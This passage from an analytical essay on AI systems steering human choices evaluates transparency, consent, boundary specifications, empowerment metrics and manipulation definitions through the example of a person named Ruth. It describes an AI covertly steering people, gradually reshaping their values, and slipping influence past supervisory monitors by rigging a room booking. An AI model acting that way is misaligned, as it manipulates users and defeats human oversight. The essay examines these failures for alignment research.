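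Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Klement (2018) found in a laboratory experiment that a default raised contributions toward reducing carbon emissions. Telling people about the default's likely influence, its purpose or both made no significant difference. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main comparisons included 210 to 333 people. With 210 people in two equal groups, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so these disclosures may have had a modest effect that the experiment missed.

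The 2025 analysis combined this experiment with 22 other publications. Open nudges changed behaviour slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.23). This advantage is uncertain, because different corrections for publication bias put it anywhere from −0.09 to 0.40, and it disappeared in the experiments that also had a group with no nudge. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 results, and almost all the experiments took place online or in a laboratory.

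Telling people about a default sometimes weakens its effect. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) describes an experiment in which the share of people giving part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50% when they learned about the default. In an online experiment in Japan in March 2024, 21% of those who had accepted a default in a hypothetical choice about food, vaccines or organ donation abandoned it after reading how defaults work. Some of them might have changed their minds anyway, but we can't tell how many because nobody was offered a second choice without the explanation.

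Michaelsen also doubts that the trials compared people who knew about the nudge with people who didn't. In several of them, only about half the participants or fewer understood the warning, and in another experiment 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out. A warning can also act as a second nudge, and in one case it influenced people more than the default it described.

Loewenstein and colleagues welcome the finding that defaults still work when people are warned about them, because it means policymakers can be honest and still get results. The finding is less encouraging for anyone who thinks openness excuses steering, since a warning is meant to let people resist. People who behave as before may have decided that the default suited them, or they may have misunderstood the warning or not bothered to think again. Only the first reason would excuse the nudge, and researchers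 mostly can't tell from the trials which one applies.

None of these experiments is much like Ruth's case. A ticked box can be described in one sentence, but a full account of what happened to her would have to cover shops, a timetable, a neighbour and two years of reading, and she would still have to guess how much each had mattered. A short warning that something was trying to get her to the coast would be true, but it might make her suspect her old friend and the harbour pilot, who know nothing about it. With either disclosure, the system would also choose when she heard it.

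### Agreeing in advance

Ruth might have asked for the steering. Some gambling websites have a "panic button" that lets customers lock themselves out of their accounts for a fixed period. Sugden cites a news report that one British firm had 2.7 million online users, who locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900. He thinks figures like this are a better guide to how many people want help with self-control than Sunstein's small survey, in which 70% said they had some issue with self-control.

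Gamblers who press the button know what it does and when they will get their accounts back. Ruth could similarly tell the system to get her into nursing school by any honest means. It might then find a retired nurse to move into the flat next door. She wouldn't know the method, but she would have chosen the aim, and she could easily tell whether the system had achieved it. That seems much closer to hiring an expert than to living in Walden Two.

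If Ruth asked the system to take her wherever it thought she would be happiest, it would be harder to say what she was agreeing to. Patients can validly consent to operations they only partly understand, so ignorance alone wouldn't invalidate her consent. But a patient knows roughly what the surgeon is trying to do, can ask another surgeon, and can expect the operation to end. Ruth wouldn't know where the system would take her or how, and she might find nobody else who understood the consequences well enough to advise her.

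The system would also be good at getting Ruth to agree. Thomas's doctor could get either answer by changing the emphasis, and a system that can predict Ruth could choose both the wording and which evening to ask her. Her agreement would mean more if she gave it before the system had arranged anything, or if someone independent asked her.

She also needs a way to stop. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all future use of it. Permanent consent to steering has the same defect. Odysseus begged his crew to untie him when he heard the Sirens, and they refused because he had told them to. Ruth could instead be released whenever she asked, but this may not help much, because the system influences whether she will want to leave and she might never ask.

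Her permission could instead expire after a year unless she renewed it, and the system could leave her surroundings alone for a few months before she decided. Then the steering wouldn't continue just because she forgot to object, and she would have some time to think without interference. She still wouldn't be back where she started, since by then she might have a lease, a job and friends in the port town.

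Even if Ruth's consent were perfect, it wouldn't cover the other people whose lives the system arranged in order to arrange hers. The system would have to ask the harbour pilot whether he minded living next door to her so that he would talk to her about ships. Once he knew the purpose, he might find it hard to talk about them naturally.

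## Attempts to close the gap by changing the specification

Warnings and consent excuse only some of the steering, so AI designers could try to forbid the rest in the specification, the formal statement of what a system may do and what it should aim for. In the evening classes example, Ruth likes both classes equally but takes the first on the list 80% of the time, so the system first lists the class it is steering her toward. A good rule would forbid the system from ordering the list this way but allow a coin toss to decide the order, whereas the boundary rule allows both.

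### Duties and silence

Dalrymple's positive goals, such as clean water and breathable air, make no difference here, because Ruth has all of them whichever class she takes. His proposed ban on communication looks more promising. In his comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, he suggests that isolated supervisory AIs of roughly human ability could check each action a superhuman system proposes and reject any they can read as a message with real content.

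The system couldn't send Ruth a list of classes, because a list has content. But suppose the college's software sorts classes by room number, and the system, which manages the building, moves the target class to room 1. The supervisors see a room booking, and the college then prints a list with the same words as before, in the order the system wanted. Stricter supervisors could count the booking as a message because somebody will eventually read a list affected by it, but that standard would also rule out ordinary actions such as repainting a bus stop.

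Dalrymple also mentions a separate test for deception. It would have to treat people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which he says isn't completely accurate. Ruth ends up with no false beliefs about either class, so the list would probably pass this test too.

A reader of the same post would also like technology to strengthen people's boundaries, so that they don't have to rely entirely on AI systems to respect them. Ruth could have a program that shuffles every list before she reads it. This defeats the system if it gets only one attempt, because she then takes the target half the time whatever the system does. But if the system can repeat the offer after each refusal, for up to three offers in total, she takes the target 87.5% of the time. The program also can't randomize other parts of her surroundings, such as who lives next door.

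### A wider boundary

Designers could instead count the order of the list as inside Ruth's boundary. Infiltration, in Critch's formula, would then include whatever the outside world reveals about the next list to an observer who already knows everything inside the boundary. When the system sets the order, this observer gains one bit by learning the system's aim, so the formula counts the steering as infiltration. But the observer would also gain one bit from learning how a coin landed if a coin set the order, so the formula treats the two cases as equally bad. A clerk who ordered the list on a whim would get the same score.

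The critic who argued that every definition of a boundary either leaks or overlaps with other people's boundaries gave the extreme example of someone declaring their entire state to be their membrane. One commenter didn't find that absurd, and compared the problem to the immune system, which lets many things in and attacks others. On this view, designers need to work out from a being's nature which interactions it would accept. That may be right, but it brings preferences back into a theory that was attractive mainly because it did without them.

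A less ambitious way to extend the boundary is to use existing law. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* notes that property and municipal boundaries vary with culture and local custom, so somebody has to choose among them. The commenter sees this as an advantage, since a system could follow whatever boundaries the law already protects. In Ruth's case, this would forbid the system to break into the college's computers but not to use a building it lawfully manages. Extending the boundary as far as existing property rights brings back the case of the man with four good roads.

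### A say in what an AI wants for you

Thomas Cederborg, who writes about what goals people should give to AI systems, thinks designers are trying to protect people at the wrong point. In a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, he imagines Bob, who wants to hurt Steve and remembers what Steve cares about. Bob has an AI create and mistreat minds that Steve would care about, without ever telling Steve. This doesn't cross Steve's boundary because none of it reaches him.

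Designers could patch that hole, but Cederborg argues that patching every hole humans can find is worth little, because a very clever AI with the goal of hurting Steve will find holes that no human could have thought of. He compares such patching to keeping the AI in a box. He is particularly worried about AI systems that take their goals from humanity as a whole. If a few fanatics who believe that heretics deserve eternal torture came to dominate the result, the system's goals would include terrible things for Steve, and Steve would have had no real influence over those goals.

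Cederborg would extend the boundary to include the process by which an AI adopts preferences about a person, so that everyone has meaningful influence over the preferences that concern them. This avoids the conflicts that arise when boundaries include property, because Steve and his neighbour would each influence only what the AI wants for them. Cederborg regards the extension as necessary but not sufficient. An AI with no wish to hurt Steve might still treat a historical monument in a way he can't bear.

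This directly addresses what is odd about the rigged list, which is that the system has a plan for Ruth. If she had a say in whether it adopted that plan and said no, the system would have no reason to put the target first.

However, a system can steer people without having a preference about any particular person. Suppose its goal is to get any eighty of the college's hundred evening students into the target class. If they all choose as Ruth does, listing the target first moves about thirty people who would otherwise have gone to the other class. Ruth is as likely to be one of them as she was before, but no preference refers to her. Designers could widen the rule to cover any plan that depends on predicting what she will do, but applied to everyone, it would also cover train timetables and school dinners.

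### Measuring what people can do

A specification could require an AI to preserve people's options rather than forbid it from influencing them. An early version, attainable utility preservation (2020), penalises an AI for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) points out that this concerns the AI's own abilities and not other people's. Swapping two lines on a list would barely affect the AI's abilities, so it would incur almost no penalty.

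Empowerment instead measures the person's abilities. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as the channel capacity between someone's actions and what happens next, meaning the largest number of bits that their actions could convey about the result. It doesn't depend on how they usually act. Ruth can take either class, and each choice reliably leads to a different result. If she chose each half the time, her choice would convey one bit, and no other way of choosing would convey more. Her empowerment is therefore one bit, whether a coin or the system orders the list.

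Yang and colleagues use a variant called effective empowerment, which is based on how the person actually behaves. This measure does change when the list is rigged. Before the order is set, an observer who expects a coin toss to decide it is completely unsure which class Ruth will take, so her choice gives the observer one bit of information. If the observer knows that the system will put its target first, her choice gives only 0.72 bits. With three offers, the outcome is almost certain and the value falls to 0.07 bits.

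| What happens | She ends up in the target | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A coin toss sets the order | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The system sets the order | 80% | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |
| The system sets the order and offers the choice up to three times | 99.2% | 1 bit | 0.07 bits |
| Nobody steers her, and she loves the target class | 99.2% | 1 bit | 0.07 bits |
| Nobody steers her, and she prefers the other class | 20% | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |
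| The system reverses that preference | 80% | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |

A low score can also mean that a person knows what they want. If Ruth loves the target class, she scores as low as if she had been given the same offer three times. Yang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing a person's score with what it would have been under a reference policy, such as an assistant acting at random. If Ruth loves the class, her score is equally low under both policies, so she has lost nothing. But the comparison fails in the last two rows, where the system turns an 80% preference for one class into an 80% preference for the other and the score stays the same. If the system had made her undecided, her score would have gone up.

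They designed the measure for a different purpose, to study what happens to bystanders. In their simulated grid worlds, an assistant moves boxes to increase one user's effective empowerment while a second person tries to move around the same space. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions, even though the assistant was not given the goal of obstructing anyone. Giving Ruth a powerful assistant to protect her options could therefore harm her neighbours, because her options are part of their surroundings.

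### Power as the range of goals within reach

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI whose sole purpose is to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve whatever they might want. It doesn't try to guess what they do want. In a small simulation, a robot with this purpose shared a space with a person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person was going.

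A revised version of the theory, by Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, defines one person's power, with their suggested setting, as

> I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

Here g is a goal the person might have, and C(g) is roughly the probability that they would achieve it if they had it, with a discount for delay. The formula adds up C(g)² over all possible goals and takes the base-2 logarithm. Two goals that Ruth could achieve for certain give log₂ 2, or one bit. Squaring gives reliable goals more weight, so four goals that she could achieve only half the time each give log₂ 1, or zero bits.

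The measure also allows for human error. Suppose that when Ruth wants a particular class, she signs up for it successfully 95% of the time if it is listed first and 85% of the time if it is listed second. Her power is log₂(0.95² + 0.85²), or about 0.70 bits. Reversing the list swaps the two probabilities and leaves her power unchanged. Heitzig and Potham intend this. Their axiom of neutrality requires that the measure not depend on which goal has which probability, because otherwise the AI would favour some goals over others.

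Repeated offers do lower Ruth's power. If the system asks again whenever she signs up for the other class, up to three times, and she wants that class, she must choose correctly every time, which she does with probability 0.85³, or about 0.61. If she wants the target, she almost always gets it. Ignoring the discount for delay, her power falls from 0.70 to 0.46 bits. So the measure detects some steering that infiltration misses, but only because Ruth makes mistakes. If she never did, her power would stay at one bit however often the system asked.

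The formula calculates what would happen if Ruth firmly wanted each thing in turn. The system steers her because she doesn't firmly want either class, or because it can influence what she comes to want. Since the formula gives her a full set of goals before it counts anything, it can't measure the system's influence over which of them she has.

A real advantage of this design, a defender could reply, is that the AI would never have wanted Ruth in a particular class, so nobody would need a formula to detect such a preference. But the AI would still care about her choices, because they affect her future power. If one class opened up more possibilities later, the AI would have a reason to list it first. If the port town offered more jobs, friends and evening classes than her own, the AI would have a reason to move her there.

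Such an AI would also do a lot of choice architecture. Heitzig and Potham calculate that it would limit how many options it gave people, because people make more mistakes with long menus. For someone whose choices are moderately reliable (a value of 2 on their scale), the best number is about six. Because the AI is neutral, it would have no reason to prefer any particular six. They also admit that it might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would leave everybody less able to get what they want. They suggest a penalty for this and call for independent attempts to break the approach.

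The protection is strongest when a person has almost no choices left. Under a setting that the 2025 version recommends, the AI couldn't take away one person's last choice between two options, however much power another person would gain. Ruth needed strong protection before that point, because the system that moved her never came close to taking away her last choice.

### Taking away the reason to steer

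Another approach leaves the system's abilities alone and changes what it gains by using them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes parts of the world as delicate if they are hard to set a goal for and easy to manipulate on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. Its method trains a system to pursue its goal while ignoring any benefit that reaches it through the delicate part.

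In their illustration, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but somebody is standing on the path, next to a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The designers then mark the person's position as delicate, so the robot calculates its rewards as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Pushing now appears to gain nothing, and it takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way, because it may respond to changes that it had no reason to cause. (Nobody has told it to help the person out.)

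The same method works on the evening classes if the designers mark Ruth's choice as delicate. The system would rate each list as if she chose the way she would have after a coin toss. It would predict that she chooses the target half the time with either list, so it would have no reason to rig the order. Of the repairs, this one deals with the example most directly.

But the method depends on marking the right thing. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on a simulated recommender system, where they marked the users' preferences. The rigged list doesn't change Ruth's preferences, since she likes the two classes equally before and after she sees it. The list influences her choice through a habit that also stays the same, so a system that ignored only changes in her preferences would still put its target first.

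If the choice itself is marked, a recruiting system has to treat Ruth's answer as fixed. It then has no reason to raise the salary or describe the job clearly, since neither would seem to affect whether she accepted. The designers also need to specify what she would have done by default. The coin toss is an obvious default for a list of two classes, but there is no obvious one for who moves in next door. Over more than one time step, experiments alone can't establish the effects the method relies on, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

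A system can change people as a side effect even when it has no reason to steer them. In the recommender simulation, the method slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' tastes, and the recommendations didn't become noticeably less accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only where undirected influence is unlikely to do harm, a condition they call stability.

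The college could easily lack that stability. Suppose it lists last term's more popular class first, to save people time. If 51 of 100 students happen to choose one class, the college lists it first, and about 80 choose it the next term and every term after that, even though nobody wanted it to win.

### Which Ruth should judge?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines the case in which a system does change what people want. In its example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would if he became a conspiracy theorist. Suppose a system tries to maximise his satisfaction as he feels it at each moment. It loses 100 points by showing him the first conspiracy theory. After that he likes them, and the system gains 100 points for each one. From the third one onwards, its total is higher than if it had not converted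 him.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but it would also hold the system to those preferences even if he later changed his mind for good reasons. It might not even protect the original preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life if he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry, which would change his preferences so that he wished it hadn't.

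"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight possible objectives and finds that each one either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. The most interesting objective, which the paper itself proposes, lets the system act only if every version of the person that it could bring about would be at least as satisfied as if it had done nothing. Among the plans that meet this condition, the system should choose one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off.

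This would have protected Ruth from the move if the Ruth who wanted to be a nurse preferred no interference, because her objection alone would have blocked it. But the Ruth who loves the sea could also veto any help with nursing school. The more capable the system, the more versions of Ruth it could bring about and the more vetoes it would face, so a system able to give her almost any set of values could hardly do anything.

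None of the eight objectives rules out the rigged list. Ruth values the two classes equally throughout, so every version of her is equally satisfied with either order. The whole approach relies on detecting changes in what people want, but much of the steering happens without changing what they want.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on this work in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that people form many of their preferences through interaction, so a system can't avoid influencing those preferences and should manage its influence over the long run. They want people's values to develop in ways that stay coherent, that people endorse on reflection, and that are "bounded against manipulation". *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from single users to populations, where the effects also depend on who is connected to whom. Both extensions make the models more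 realistic, but the effectiveness of a limit on manipulation still depends on how well manipulation is defined.

### Whether manipulation has a definition

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a good enough definition of manipulation exists. He is working on AI whose motives would loosely resemble human social drives. He worries that its desire for happy humans would gradually wear down its respect for their wishes, and he would like a definition firm enough to prevent that. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay posted on 11 May 2026, he reviews the candidates, finds none he can use, and offers an explanation for the failure.

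People ordinarily think of a choice as starting with the person who makes it. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, they trace the act past Ahmed to Bob and say that Bob manipulated him. This works only because they stop at somebody's will, as if nothing had caused it. But every want has causes, including upbringing, hunger and recent conversations. Byrnes argues that the better a mind can predict people, the less use it will have for a stopping point. Such a mind would see a person's deepest desires as one more thing that responds to circumstances.

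He adds that people tend to describe the same influence as advice when they approve of it and as manipulation when they don't. An AI trying to avoid manipulating anyone could therefore shift people's values step by step while classifying each step as good advice.

One candidate Byrnes takes seriously is an AI that gives people relevant information but doesn't care what they end up wanting. He grants that this fits ordinary intuitions well, but he rejects it because of how he expects advanced AI to be used, rather than because it allows manipulation. He thinks the most important use will be to discover surprising truths, especially about how to make AI safe, and explain them to people. Nobody explains a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it. He wants something like an argumentative expert who notices where people are confused and keeps looking for better ways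 to correct them. An AI like that is trying to change people's beliefs, and their beliefs affect what they want.

This is a strong reason against complete indifference, but it has less force for surroundings. An AI can care whether Ruth understands the figures on nursing waiting lists without caring where she lives. A commenter on the essay suggests a rule of this kind, under which the AI would try to make people fully understand the evidence but wouldn't try to influence their conclusions. That would rule out rigging the list of classes, but it would be less reliable over two years, because somebody still has to decide which subjects Ruth should understand. For example, an AI that wanted her to understand life by the sea might introduce her to a harbour pilot.

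Max Harms, another alignment researcher, had proposed a cruder rule as a stopgap: penalise an AI for changing a person's values from what they would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes objected that even plain facts change what people want. Harms replied in the comments that the rule concerns what people value for its own sake, so the AI can still change their plans. For example, it may tell someone that a shop is closed so that they don't go, but it shouldn't use harrowing stories to change how much they care about pigs, unless it needs to offset some other pressure on them. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but said he still had no idea how to give such an abstract goal to the kind of AI he studies.

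The distinction is helpful, and it shows that little of Ruth's case is about values. Her fondness for the sea might count as a change of the pig kind. The job offer, the waiting lists and her friend's invitation are more like news about the shop, because they changed her plans. Harms's rule allows an AI to report that a shop is closed, but it doesn't prevent the AI from closing the shop.

Byrnes also discusses *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), in which Jacob Cannell argued that much of the complexity of human values grows out of a general drive for empowerment. Byrnes took him to be suggesting that an advanced AI would learn what it means not to be manipulated itself, and could then apply the idea to people. He was sceptical, because an AI that wants paperclips resists changes to its goals only in order to get more paperclips. Unlike people, it isn't still working out what it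 wants. Cannell agreed that being empowered isn't the same as being free from manipulation. He went further than Byrnes, saying that an AI that aimed to empower people might find that manipulating them was the best way to maximise their long-term potential. He thinks every approach to alignment faces this trade-off, as parents do with their children.

Another commenter makes the best argument against Byrnes's pessimism. A general intelligence probably solves large problems by dividing them into smaller ones, and the parts working on the small problems mustn't hijack one another. If so, any capable mind must already contain some workable form of non-manipulation, and researchers might find it. Byrnes answers that human thought isn't really divided this way, and that people keep the larger goal at the back of their minds while they work on a detail. The commenter admits that the argument doesn't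 provide a definition of non-manipulation.

Others in the discussion would settle for human judgment. A person could tell an AI not to do anything that person would consider manipulation, and to ask about doubtful cases. That seems workable for conversations, where the doubtful cases are things the AI is about to say. But Ruth would have to judge room bookings, shop prices and flat lettings. If the system made fifty decisions a day that might affect her, a year's list would have more than 18,000 entries, and the system would have to choose their order.
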